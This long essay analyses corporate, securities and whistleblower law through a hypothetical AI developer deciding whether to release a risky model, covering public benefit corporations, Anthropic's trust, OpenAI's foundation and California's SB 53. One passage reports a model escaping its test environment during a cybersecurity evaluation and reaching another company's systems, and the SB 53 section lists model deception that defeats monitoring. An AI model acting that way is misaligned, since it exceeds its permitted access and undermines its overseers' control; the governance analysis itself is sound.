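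Delaware's closest equivalent involves craigslist, a classified advertising website that earned far less than it could have. Its two controlling stockholders adopted a plan to limit the influence of eBay, which owned about 28 per cent, and defended it as a way to preserve the site's public-service culture. The Court of Chancery struck the plan down in 2010, holding that people who choose to run a for-profit corporation can't adopt a policy that openly aims not to maximise its economic value for stockholders. The ruling did not require craigslist to charge for more advertisements. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to limit profit, because they must balance it against other interests.

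The limits are tightest when a company is for sale. In 1985, Revlon's directors favoured one bidder partly to protect people who had lent the company money. Delaware's Supreme Court held the following year that directors who have decided to sell control must seek the best price for stockholders. Larkfield's board could refuse to sell to anyone, but if it agreed to a cash sale, it could not accept a lower offer on the grounds that the buyer had better safeguards.

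Scholars disagree about how much these cases prove. Lynn Stout, a law professor, argued in 2008 that the court did not need the famous passage about Ford to reach its result and that courts rarely enforce it. Leo Strine, who later wrote the Blue Bell opinion, replied to such arguments in 2015 that Delaware directors may help other people only as a means of benefiting stockholders. Both could be right about Larkfield, because a chief executive who calls a delay good for the company will almost never lose in court but might lose after calling it bad for the company.

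### Delay or release?

Suppose that before the vote the chief executive settles on a risk estimate between the safety lead's and the consultant's, a 2 per cent chance that releasing the model now would cause $100 billion of harm. If the harm occurred, Larkfield would have to pay for a fifth of it, because many victims could not trace their losses to the company. A delay would remove the danger and cost Larkfield $1 billion.

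The expected harm from release is 0.02 × $100 billion, or $2 billion, so for society a delay is worth its cost. Larkfield's expected payment is only 0.02 × $20 billion, or $0.4 billion, so a delay leaves the company $0.6 billion worse off. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on the chance of disaster.

| Chance of disaster | Expected harm to everyone | Expected payment by Larkfield | Cheaper for everyone | Cheaper for Larkfield |
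|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion | Release | Release |
| 2% | $2 billion | $0.4 billion | Delay | Release |
| 8% | $8 billion | $1.6 billion | Delay | Delay |

Society should prefer a delay whenever the chance exceeds 1 per cent. A delay saves Larkfield money only if the chance exceeds 5 per cent, which is also the safety lead's estimate. Between those figures, the company's interests conflict with the public's.

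In a 1970 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that executives work for the stockholders and should make as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". An executive who spends company money on a public cause is in effect taxing the stockholders without having been elected to do so. Stockholders who care about the cause can give to it themselves. On this view, Larkfield should release the model if the law permits it, and legislators should make companies pay for all the harm they cause. But one could argue that imposing a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe on strangers violates ethical custom.

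Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, also economists, replied in 2017 that companies should serve their stockholders' welfare, which includes their moral concerns as well as the market value of their shares. Friedman's division of labour works only if stockholders can use the profits to undo the harm. Larkfield's stockholders can't, because releasing the model gains them $0.6 billion and costs other people an expected $1.6 billion, and no donation could bring back people killed in an attack. Only the company can prevent the harm, and preventing it is far cheaper than repairing it.

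Hart and Zingales would let stockholders vote on such choices. Someone who owns one ten-thousandth of Larkfield would gain $60,000 from the release. If she gave a dollar of harm to strangers a thousandth of the weight of a dollar of her own, the $1.6 billion of harm would count as $1.6 million to her, and she would still vote to delay. But a vote on Larkfield's model would be hard to arrange without revealing the test results, and it would leave out most of the people at risk.

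Delaware has not adopted this view. In 2024 a Meta stockholder argued that the company's directors should consider the damage Meta did to its stockholders' other investments. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case, reasoning that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that company. Even so, a majority of Larkfield's stockholders could elect directors who shared their concerns.

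The chief executive could still lawfully delay at a 2 per cent risk. The $0.4 billion counts only what Larkfield would have to pay victims. If investors value the company at $60 billion and a disaster would destroy it, stockholders face an expected loss of 0.02 × $60 billion, or $1.2 billion, which is more than the delay costs. Even a smaller disaster could drive away customers and staff or prompt lawmakers to ban the product. The estimates are also rough, so he could reasonably allow for error. If he informs himself and honestly concludes that the delay is in Larkfield's long-term interest, a court won't second-guess his decision.

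The executive must sincerely believe the business reasons he gives for a delay. Judges infer what people thought from what they did and wrote, so an email admitting that those reasons were a pretext would be damaging. The rule therefore favours executives who think safety serves the company's interests, as many probably do. It gives less protection to one who thinks a disaster would be terrible for the world but tolerable for Larkfield. Even he would be much more likely to lose his job than to be ordered to pay damages, because stockholders would struggle to prove what a few months' delay had cost them.

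### When the board overrules the chief executive

The business judgment rule protects the board's decision to release just as it would a decision to delay, so the chief executive cannot rely on his own judgment to override the vote. As a director, he may still ask the board to record his dissent in the minutes, and he may bring new evidence to the next meeting.

A chief executive who won't accept this can be dismissed, as Demoulas was in 2025. He had told his directors in 2012 that there was "only one boss in the company", and the board that dismissed him saw his resistance to oversight as a threat. If Larkfield's directors dismissed their chief executive for stalling the launch or quietly encouraging the engineers to strike, the court would probably uphold their decision.

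An executive's duty to obey the directors ends when the law forbids a launch, because directors can't authorise a knowing violation of the law, even a profitable one. An executive who believes that a release would break the company's published safety framework, and so break California law, should refuse to take part and tell the directors why. But a sincere belief that the launch is immoral doesn't give the executive the power to override the directors.

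Directors have a right to resign, and resigning would itself be a breach of duty only in extreme circumstances, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Breach Of Fiduciary Duty Claims* (2026). It describes a June 2026 decision in which the Court of Chancery rejected a claim that the chair of a biotech company had breached his duty by resigning, allegedly to leave the board deadlocked. Both of Larkfield's dissenting directors could therefore resign in protest, but the remaining five would then be unanimous.

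At a public company, a director's resignation can also inform the public. Federal rules require the company to announce it within four business days. If the director left over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director wrote about it. The company doesn't have to give such an explanation when an officer who is not a director leaves. Larkfield is still private, so its directors could leave without the public learning why.

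### What investors must not be misled about

The chief executive's duty to follow the board doesn't include deceiving investors. Rule 10b-5, a federal regulation, forbids false or misleading statements about important facts in connection with buying or selling securities. It applies to private companies as well as public ones, so it covers the investment round that depends on Larkfield's launch. A violation requires an intent to deceive or, in most courts, a high degree of recklessness.

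Larkfield does not have to volunteer everything it knows. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that silence alone does not violate the part of the rule on misleading statements. But the company cannot tell investors half the truth. If it tells them that its safeguards blocked most dangerous requests, it may also have to reveal that the model gave untrained people useful help towards a biological weapon. Courts judge the importance of a possible event by its probability and its size, and a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that could bankrupt Larkfield would probably be important enough.

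Opinions can mislead as well. The chief executive could tell investors that the board considers the model safe, as long as he didn't suggest that the directors were unanimous. He could not say that he himself considers it safe, and he would have to refuse if the directors told him to say so.

A claim that a company misled investors about safety can succeed even when a claim that it failed to oversee safety does not. A federal court refused to dismiss a lawsuit over what Boeing had told investors about its commitment to safety, although the Delaware claim about the same door plug failed. Yim and colleagues explain that the federal case concerned Boeing's statements about its oversight, while the Delaware case concerned the oversight itself. The investors have not won yet, and in August 2026 an appeals court ruled that they could not proceed as a class because they had no reliable way to calculate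 everyone's losses.

False claims about AI can also count as fraud under Delaware law. The Court of Chancery ruled in 2026 that a company may be liable if it attracts investment by claiming that an AI product works when it doesn't, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026). That case was about exaggerated abilities, but an invented safety record could deceive investors in much the same way. Board papers are often the main evidence. Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* points out that the same records can protect a company or expose it. Larkfield's board papers would show what the directors knew when they approved the launch.

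If Larkfield goes public, its chief executive and finance chief will have to certify personally that, to their knowledge, each quarterly and annual report contains no important falsehood or misleading omission. They will also have to tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in financial controls and any fraud by managers. A wilfully false certification can bring up to 20 years in prison. An overruled chief executive who stays in the job may therefore have to choose, every three months, between correcting a misleading report and refusing to sign it.

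### The lawyer's duty to report up the ladder

Larkfield's lawyers represent the company, not its chief executive or safety lead. Under a federal rule adopted after the Enron scandal, lawyers who handle a public company's securities matters must tell its chief legal officer about credible evidence of a serious securities violation or breach of fiduciary duty. If they get no adequate response, they must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. State ethics rules impose a similar duty on a private company's lawyers when they know that someone is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the company substantial injury.

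These rules could help the safety lead if the chief executive had hidden her results from the directors. They help much less at Larkfield, where the directors have seen the results and voted, because the reporting these rules require ends at the board. The duty to report may not apply if the danger is lawful. Lawyers also have limited freedom to warn anyone outside the company. Most states let them reveal confidential information to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, but California, where Larkfield has its offices, lets them do so only to prevent a crime.

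## The case for company structures that rank safety above profit

In an ordinary company, once the directors have heard a warning and rejected it, there is nobody else inside the company to appeal to, so Larkfield's safety lead can only accept the launch, resign or take her warning outside. People who hold the third position think founders can spare her that choice by designing the company so that someone who gains nothing from a launch has power over the board or over releases. An insider could then get a dangerous model stopped without defying anybody.

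OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to create company structures that rank safety above profit. Both are public benefit corporations. A charitable foundation chooses directors at OpenAI, and a trust does so at Anthropic.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

Section 362 of the Delaware Code requires the people who manage a public benefit corporation to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic (2026) states that its mission is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

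Section 365 places the balancing duty on the directors. Delaying Larkfield's model would cost the company $1 billion. Releasing it with a 2 per cent chance of disaster would cost the company an expected $0.4 billion and other people an expected $1.6 billion. If the directors treat each dollar of harm to other people as equal to w dollars of harm to the company, they should delay when 1 < 0.4 + 1.6w, or when w is more than 0.375. A director who gives other people half the weight of stockholders would therefore delay, while one who gives them a quarter would release. The statute sets no weights, so either decision could be lawful.

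Such a decision satisfies a director's fiduciary duty if it is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not usually count as a conflict of interest. The test resembles the business judgment rule, but the directors do not need a business reason. They could record in the minutes that a delay was bad for Larkfield but right for the public without weakening their defense in court. Section 365 mentions only directors, so an officer who wanted the same protection would be wise to get the board's approval.

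The legal form also loosens the Revlon rule on selling a company. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors could not have refused Elon Musk's very high offer even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price, and Larkfield's board could likewise prefer a buyer with better safeguards.

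Outsiders can't enforce the balance, because directors owe them no duty under section 365 and section 367 lets only stockholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the shares sue. At a listed company, the threshold is 2 per cent or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. While Larkfield is private and worth $60 billion, plaintiffs would together need $1.2 billion of its stock. After a listing, the safety lead's $2 million of stock would be just enough for her to sue. She would still have to show that the directors' decision failed the test in section 365, and they could cite their consultant in their defence.

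A public benefit corporation must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit. Unless its certificate requires more, it need not publish the report or use anyone else's standard. Judges have had little chance to say what a fair balance is. Only a few public benefit corporations have listed shares, including the glasses seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. Boston 25 News notes that all of them are much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI. The legal form allows directors to put safety first but doesn't require it, so much depends on who chooses the directors.

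### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering closed the next day, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The buyers received a financial stake in the company but little say in running it, because Anthropic's stock comes in five classes. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the role of each class, based on the registration statement (S-1) Anthropic filed in October.

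| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and employees | One vote per share; at most 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the trust's directors | No |
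| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the part of this design that would matter most in a dispute like Larkfield's. Anthropic created it in 2023 and intends it to have five trustees with expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security and no financial interest in the company. Under the S-1, they have no authority over daily management and strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), and they can't dismiss the chief executive. To stop a launch, the trustees would have to persuade the directors, or replace enough of them for a new majority to forbid it.

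Accounts differ on how many of the seven directors the trust can replace. According to most, including NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), it can replace four, and the founders in effect control the other three seats. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, though, the trust controls only three seats outright. It also nominates a seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

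Head Topics is a weak source, since it rewrites news reports partly by machine and slightly misstates the founders' share of the vote, but two better sources are consistent with its account. Zvi, who read the S-1 closely, also calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the rest. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard, says Anthropic is putting Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on the nominating committee. If Head Topics is right, the trust and the founders could each choose three directors in a dispute, and neither could replace the seventh on its own.

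The founders decide by majority how to vote their Class F share, so four people can determine most stockholder votes. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A stock. The arrangement ends about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

The founders can also take part in abolishing the trust. NPR reports that this requires the approval of all seven and a majority vote of the stockholders with voting rights, so a single founder who sided with the trustees could block it.

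Anthropic has warned investors that putting its mission first may cost them money. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, it told them to expect decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests" and said it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports a further warning that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other stockholders. These warnings give the company some legal protection, because an investor who sued over Anthropic holding back a profitable model would struggle to argue that the company had hidden the possibility.

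### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began as a charity and later moved its commercial work into a business that the charity controlled. It turned that business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

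The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change in return for certain conditions. One of Delaware's conditions ranks safety above profit by requiring the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety or security. That mission is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity.

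If Larkfield had such a rule, the directors would no longer take the $1 billion cost of a delay into account. They could still release the model if they thought its benefits to the public outweighed the danger. They would also still have to choose between the safety lead's estimate of 5 per cent and the consultant's much lower one.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power than Anthropic's trustees, who would have to change the board's mind or its membership to stop a release. Under OpenAI's agreement with California, the committee can require changes to safety measures and can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The power to halt a release is close to what supporters of the third position want. But Stokel-Walker explains that unless the committee steps in, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides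 whether a model is safe enough to release.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. Delaware's conditions let him attend the company's board meetings and receive the same information as its directors. They also called for the foundation to have at least two directors, including him, who do not serve on the company's board. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

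Many of the foundation's other directors do serve on both boards. If the company's board ignored a danger, these people would have to vote at the foundation to remove themselves from the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, thinks the conditions protect the mission better than earlier proposals would have. But she told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also has a financial stake. Its directors can't keep the money, but its charitable work depends largely on the value of its shares, which a long delay could reduce.

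### Founder control without a mission

Most AI developers have no such foundation or trust. Some of the largest are ordinary companies whose founders control the votes. Mondaq's *Transfer Traps* explains that at companies such as Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, the founders' shares carry several votes each and the public's carry one or none, so the founders can keep a majority of the votes after selling most of the company. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta this way.

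Founder control protects a cautious decision from investors. The other stockholders could not vote Zuckerberg out for holding back a dangerous model, or for releasing it. For years Meta resisted shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject, according to The Straits Times. A safety lead at Meta has to persuade Zuckerberg, either directly or through the directors he can replace.

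Anthropic's founders have similar power over ordinary stockholders, but seven people share it and a trust chooses about half the board. Anthropic's safety policy therefore depends less on any one person's judgment, though it still depends heavily on a group who have worked together for years.

### The White House Accord

Six companies promised a milder version of these structures on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

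The accord would make the most difference at a company with no safety body of its own. Even there, the committee would be made up of directors who answer to whoever elects them, and at Meta that is Zuckerberg. An auditor could help Larkfield's safety lead if it saw her test results and could report them to someone who had not already voted for the launch.

A large developer could give these promises some legal force by including them in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires it to follow.

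### Do the founders keep control?

Critics of Anthropic's structure say it leaves the founders in charge. Michael Hiltzik, a columnist for the Los Angeles Times, calls their control "impregnable" by design. He also thinks it's unclear what would happen if the trustees decided the founders were no longer devoted to safety and tried to use the board majority against them.

Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay an advanced model for more tests, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their power. Zvi also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

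Anthropic's founders and employees would lose the most money from a delay. Each founder sold about $280 million of stock in the offering, based on the share counts in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and kept a stake that NPR values at more than $20 billion. The company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion, an average of almost $44 million each.

Anthropic's S-1 describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and their votes do protect that mission from investors who care only about returns. The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. According to Zvi, employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so those with the most say on the matters that class decides have also given up the most. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said Anthropic would take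 as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure.

The pledges weaken the financial objection but don't remove it, since a fifth of $20 billion is still $4 billion. Amodei's promise is also hard to reconcile with Zvi's reading of the S-1, which is that Anthropic will not slow development unless the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research.

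A better defence of the founders is that the trustees could be wrong as well. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first five. Two of those trustees, including Christiano, left within a year, and the trust was slow to replace them. Zvi thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. If he is right, the trustees might defer to a board that had hired a respectable consultant, as Larkfield's board did.

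### What the trustees know and who can enforce the mission

Trustees can respond only to dangers they hear about. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that the trustees would receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Releasing another model might not qualify. The decision might not even reach the directors whom the trust elected, because Frazier has seen no explicit requirement that Anthropic's executives leave such decisions to the board. OpenAI's arrangement is better on this point because the chair of its safety committee can attend board meetings, though he still depends on what the executives tell the board.

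An insider could fill the gap, but neither structure clearly gives her the right to. Suppose Larkfield had a trust like Anthropic's and the safety lead sent her results to a trustee. The trustee would be neither her employer nor her manager, so Larkfield could accuse her of breaching her confidentiality agreement. California's SB 53 might not protect her either, because a trustee is arguably not among the recipients it covers. Larkfield could solve both problems by giving its safety staff a written right to contact the trustees. The trustees would also need to be able to act quickly, because the launch is three weeks away.

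Outsiders know even less, because companies do not have to publish much about how they are governed. Aprill thinks this makes it hard to judge how well the arrangements work. Anthropic's stock listing has helped slightly, because federal rules on disclosing directors' resignations now apply to the company.

If the trustees did nothing, hardly anyone could force them to act. In 2023, the company and groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough could enforce the trust's terms. But the company includes the founders, and the stockholders may want the model released. Stockholders with $2 million of shares, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price, could sue Anthropic's directors for failing to balance the three interests, but they would face the lenient test in section 365. The people who would die in an attack have no claim under either arrangement.

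OpenAI's mission has stronger outside protection, because two elected state attorneys general negotiated the terms and have legal authority over charities. They can investigate and go to court without owning any shares. But they have no seats on OpenAI's board and do not routinely see its test results. If the directors weighed profit in a safety decision, or the safety committee never learned of a dangerous result, the attorneys general would probably find out only from someone inside the company.

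## The case for protected reports to the authorities

Governments depend heavily on AI company employees to learn about dangers inside those companies. Supporters of the fourth position want Larkfield's safety lead to be free to report her concerns to an official in confidence, even if the company objects, and want the law to stop Larkfield from punishing her for it. They think both protections should apply even if the launch is legal.

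A confidential report avoids several of the objections to disclosure. An official can read the test results without instructions for building a weapon becoming public. Elected officials also answer to the people an attack might kill, whereas Larkfield's directors answer mainly to stockholders.

Confidentiality also weakens the unilateralist's curse, under which there was a 79 per cent chance that at least one of the thirty people who saw the results would disclose them by mistake. A mistaken disclosure to a newspaper does harm at once, but a mistaken report to an agency does serious harm only if the agency makes the same mistake. An agency that catches nine in ten false alarms would cut the chance of harm to about 8 per cent. One that judged no better than a coin toss would cut it only to 39 per cent, so the argument depends partly on the agency's competence.

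### Laws that protect reports of lawbreaking

American law already protects many reports to government, but nearly always on condition that the employee suspects a violation of the law.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the Enron fraud. It protects employees of public companies who report what they reasonably believe to be certain kinds of fraud or a violation of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets. Anthropic's employees gained this protection when the company listed its shares. Larkfield is private, so its safety lead generally does not have it.

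The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies and offers rewards, but it protects only people who report to the SEC. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that it did not protect Paul Somers, a former vice-president of Digital Realty, because he had complained only to his managers. The safety lead would also lack the Act's protection if she reported a securities violation only to the board.

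Both laws could help her only if she can describe the danger as a wrong done to investors. She might have something to report if Larkfield told investors that its safeguards worked and left out her results, but not if it told them the truth about a dangerous launch.

California Labor Code section 1102.5 is broader. It protects employees who report a suspected violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, if they have reasonable cause for the suspicion. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. But it does not cover a danger that involves no violation of the law.

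In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee if they had foreseen the escape and warned a government body beforehand.

### Agreements that keep people away from regulators

A right to report does little for someone who has signed an agreement not to use it. SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can punish a company for the wording of its agreements even if nobody has tried to report anything. In September 2023 it fined D. E. Shaw, an investment firm, $10 million over agreements with its employees, and Monolith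 Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over agreements with departing staff.

In July 2024 it emerged that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employee agreements. They alleged that the agreements made employees give up their right to whistleblower rewards, required them to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and threatened to punish criticism of the company, with no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Sam Altman about the allegations, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

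The complaint gave OpenAI's staff a way to challenge the agreements without proving that any model was dangerous. But the rule protects only communication with one agency about one body of law. An agreement could comply with it and still prohibit staff from reporting to a public health agency about biological weapons.

### California's SB 53

California was the first state to write whistleblower protections specifically for AI developers, and its law is unusually detailed. The protections have applied since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*.

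Whether someone is a "covered employee" depends on what counts as a critical safety incident. The act lists four kinds:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes injury or property damage;
- harm resulting from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model, outside a test, that defeats its developer's controls or monitoring and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

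A security engineer who guards the weights therefore probably qualifies, and Larkfield's chief executive arguably does too. Larkfield's two dissenting directors do not qualify unless they are also employees. The act does not mention former employees, so the safety lead would be wise to report before resigning.

If she has reasonable cause, she may report either a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act's rules for developers. A biological danger counts as catastrophic only if the model provides "expert-level assistance" and the information is not publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form. Larkfield could argue that its model gave untrained people useful help but not expert help, or that textbooks contain the same facts. A test comparing people who used the model with people who had only a search engine would help her answer the second argument.

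Her second ground may be easier to prove. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so she could report Larkfield if it published a test summary that hid the worst results. An engineer outside the safety team could report that too, under section 1102.5.

She can report to the attorney general through a whistleblower hotline. Her report is exempt from California's public records law, but the attorney general may send it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security.

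Larkfield may not adopt or enforce any policy or contract that prevents such a report, so her confidentiality agreement would not stop her from making one. Larkfield might still threaten a federal trade-secret claim, because that law's immunity covers only reports of suspected violations, but a suit brought to punish her would probably count as retaliation. The company must also tell covered employees about their rights, through either a notice permanently posted in the workplace or a written notice each year.

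Large developers such as Larkfield must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An employee who uses it needs only a good-faith belief, a lower standard than reasonable cause. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with officers and directors, except those the employee has accused of wrongdoing. Larkfield's launch is three weeks away, so the first update and the report to the board could both arrive after it.

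If Larkfield punishes the safety lead, she can sue. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. Larkfield must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. Shifting the burden of proof matters because employers seldom admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 would place most of the burden of proof on OpenAI, but only if her concerns met the act's high threshold for catastrophe, which seems unlikely.

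The safety lead can also ask for a temporary court order before trial. The judge must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and must consider whether her treatment would discourage colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. A court can award her legal fees if she wins. But the act's civil penalty of up to $1 million applies to breaches of the safety rules, not to retaliation, so she would normally have to bring the case herself.

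The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. This exception could become important for companies that work with the military, because a Pentagon contract with tight secrecy terms might block a report to California's attorney general.

Nobody has published a count of the reports made in the act's first year. The attorney general must produce an anonymised summary every year from 1 January 2027. One of the safety employees OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said he was dismissed because of his contacts with outside safety organisations, which the act does not protect.

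### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, a similar law for frontier developers that takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no comparable whistleblower clause, so employees there have to rely on section 740 of the state's general Labor Law. Section 740 protects people who report violations or activity by their employer that they reasonably believe poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. It also covers many independent contractors. Employees must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for imminent and serious danger.

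Illinois also has a frontier safety law, and since 2025 its general Whistleblower Act has protected reports of substantial and specific dangers. So an engineer in Larkfield's position could have better protection in New York or Chicago than in San Francisco, where the danger provision covers only safety staff who report catastrophic dangers.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal law would remove these differences. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025, with three sponsors from each party. One reason his office gave for the bill, in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage reports to the federal government. Twenty-two groups backed the bill in a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee released. They argued that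 technology insiders had often disclosed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

According to The Legal 500, the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". An AI security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology. An engineer who discovered that Larkfield guards its weights badly could report it on this ground, so the bill would serve some of the security interests that people cite against disclosure. An AI violation is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

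The safety lead needs the second half of that definition, which sets no minimum number of victims. Larkfield would argue that it responded appropriately by hiring a consultant, debating and voting. She would not have to prove otherwise, because a reasonable belief is enough.

She could report to Congress, the Justice Department, a regulator or her own managers. If Larkfield punished her, she would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if it had not decided within 180 days. Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026) lists reinstatement and double back pay among the remedies. Larkfield could not make her waive these rights in a contract, or use an agreement signed before the dispute to force her claims into private arbitration.

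Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. In late September Grassley also tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains that any one senator can block this shortcut. The bill did not pass, and The Legal 500 still described it as pending on 5 November.

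Other AI bills were also having trouble that month. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a bill requiring an emergency off switch in advanced AI systems when its sponsor sought unanimous consent, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not introduce a joint safety bill before the November election.

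Democrats won majorities in both chambers in that election, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that have not passed expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters will have to reintroduce the protections unless they become law before then.

### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who also supports Grassley's bill, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House proposal that included a weaker version. Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covers current and former employees and contractors. It has the same Labor Department route and 180-day limit as S. 1792 and provides for reinstatement, double back pay and a ban on waivers.

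Section 113 differs mainly in defining an "AI violation" only as a violation of federal law, which leaves out security vulnerabilities and unaddressed dangers. It does protect "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees, one of which covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The safety lead could argue that this cross-reference gives private workers the same protection. Larkfield could reply that Congress wrote those paragraphs for government workers, and that the drafters would have put danger in the definition if they had meant to cover it. An employee should not have to risk her job because the law is unclear about whether it protects her report.

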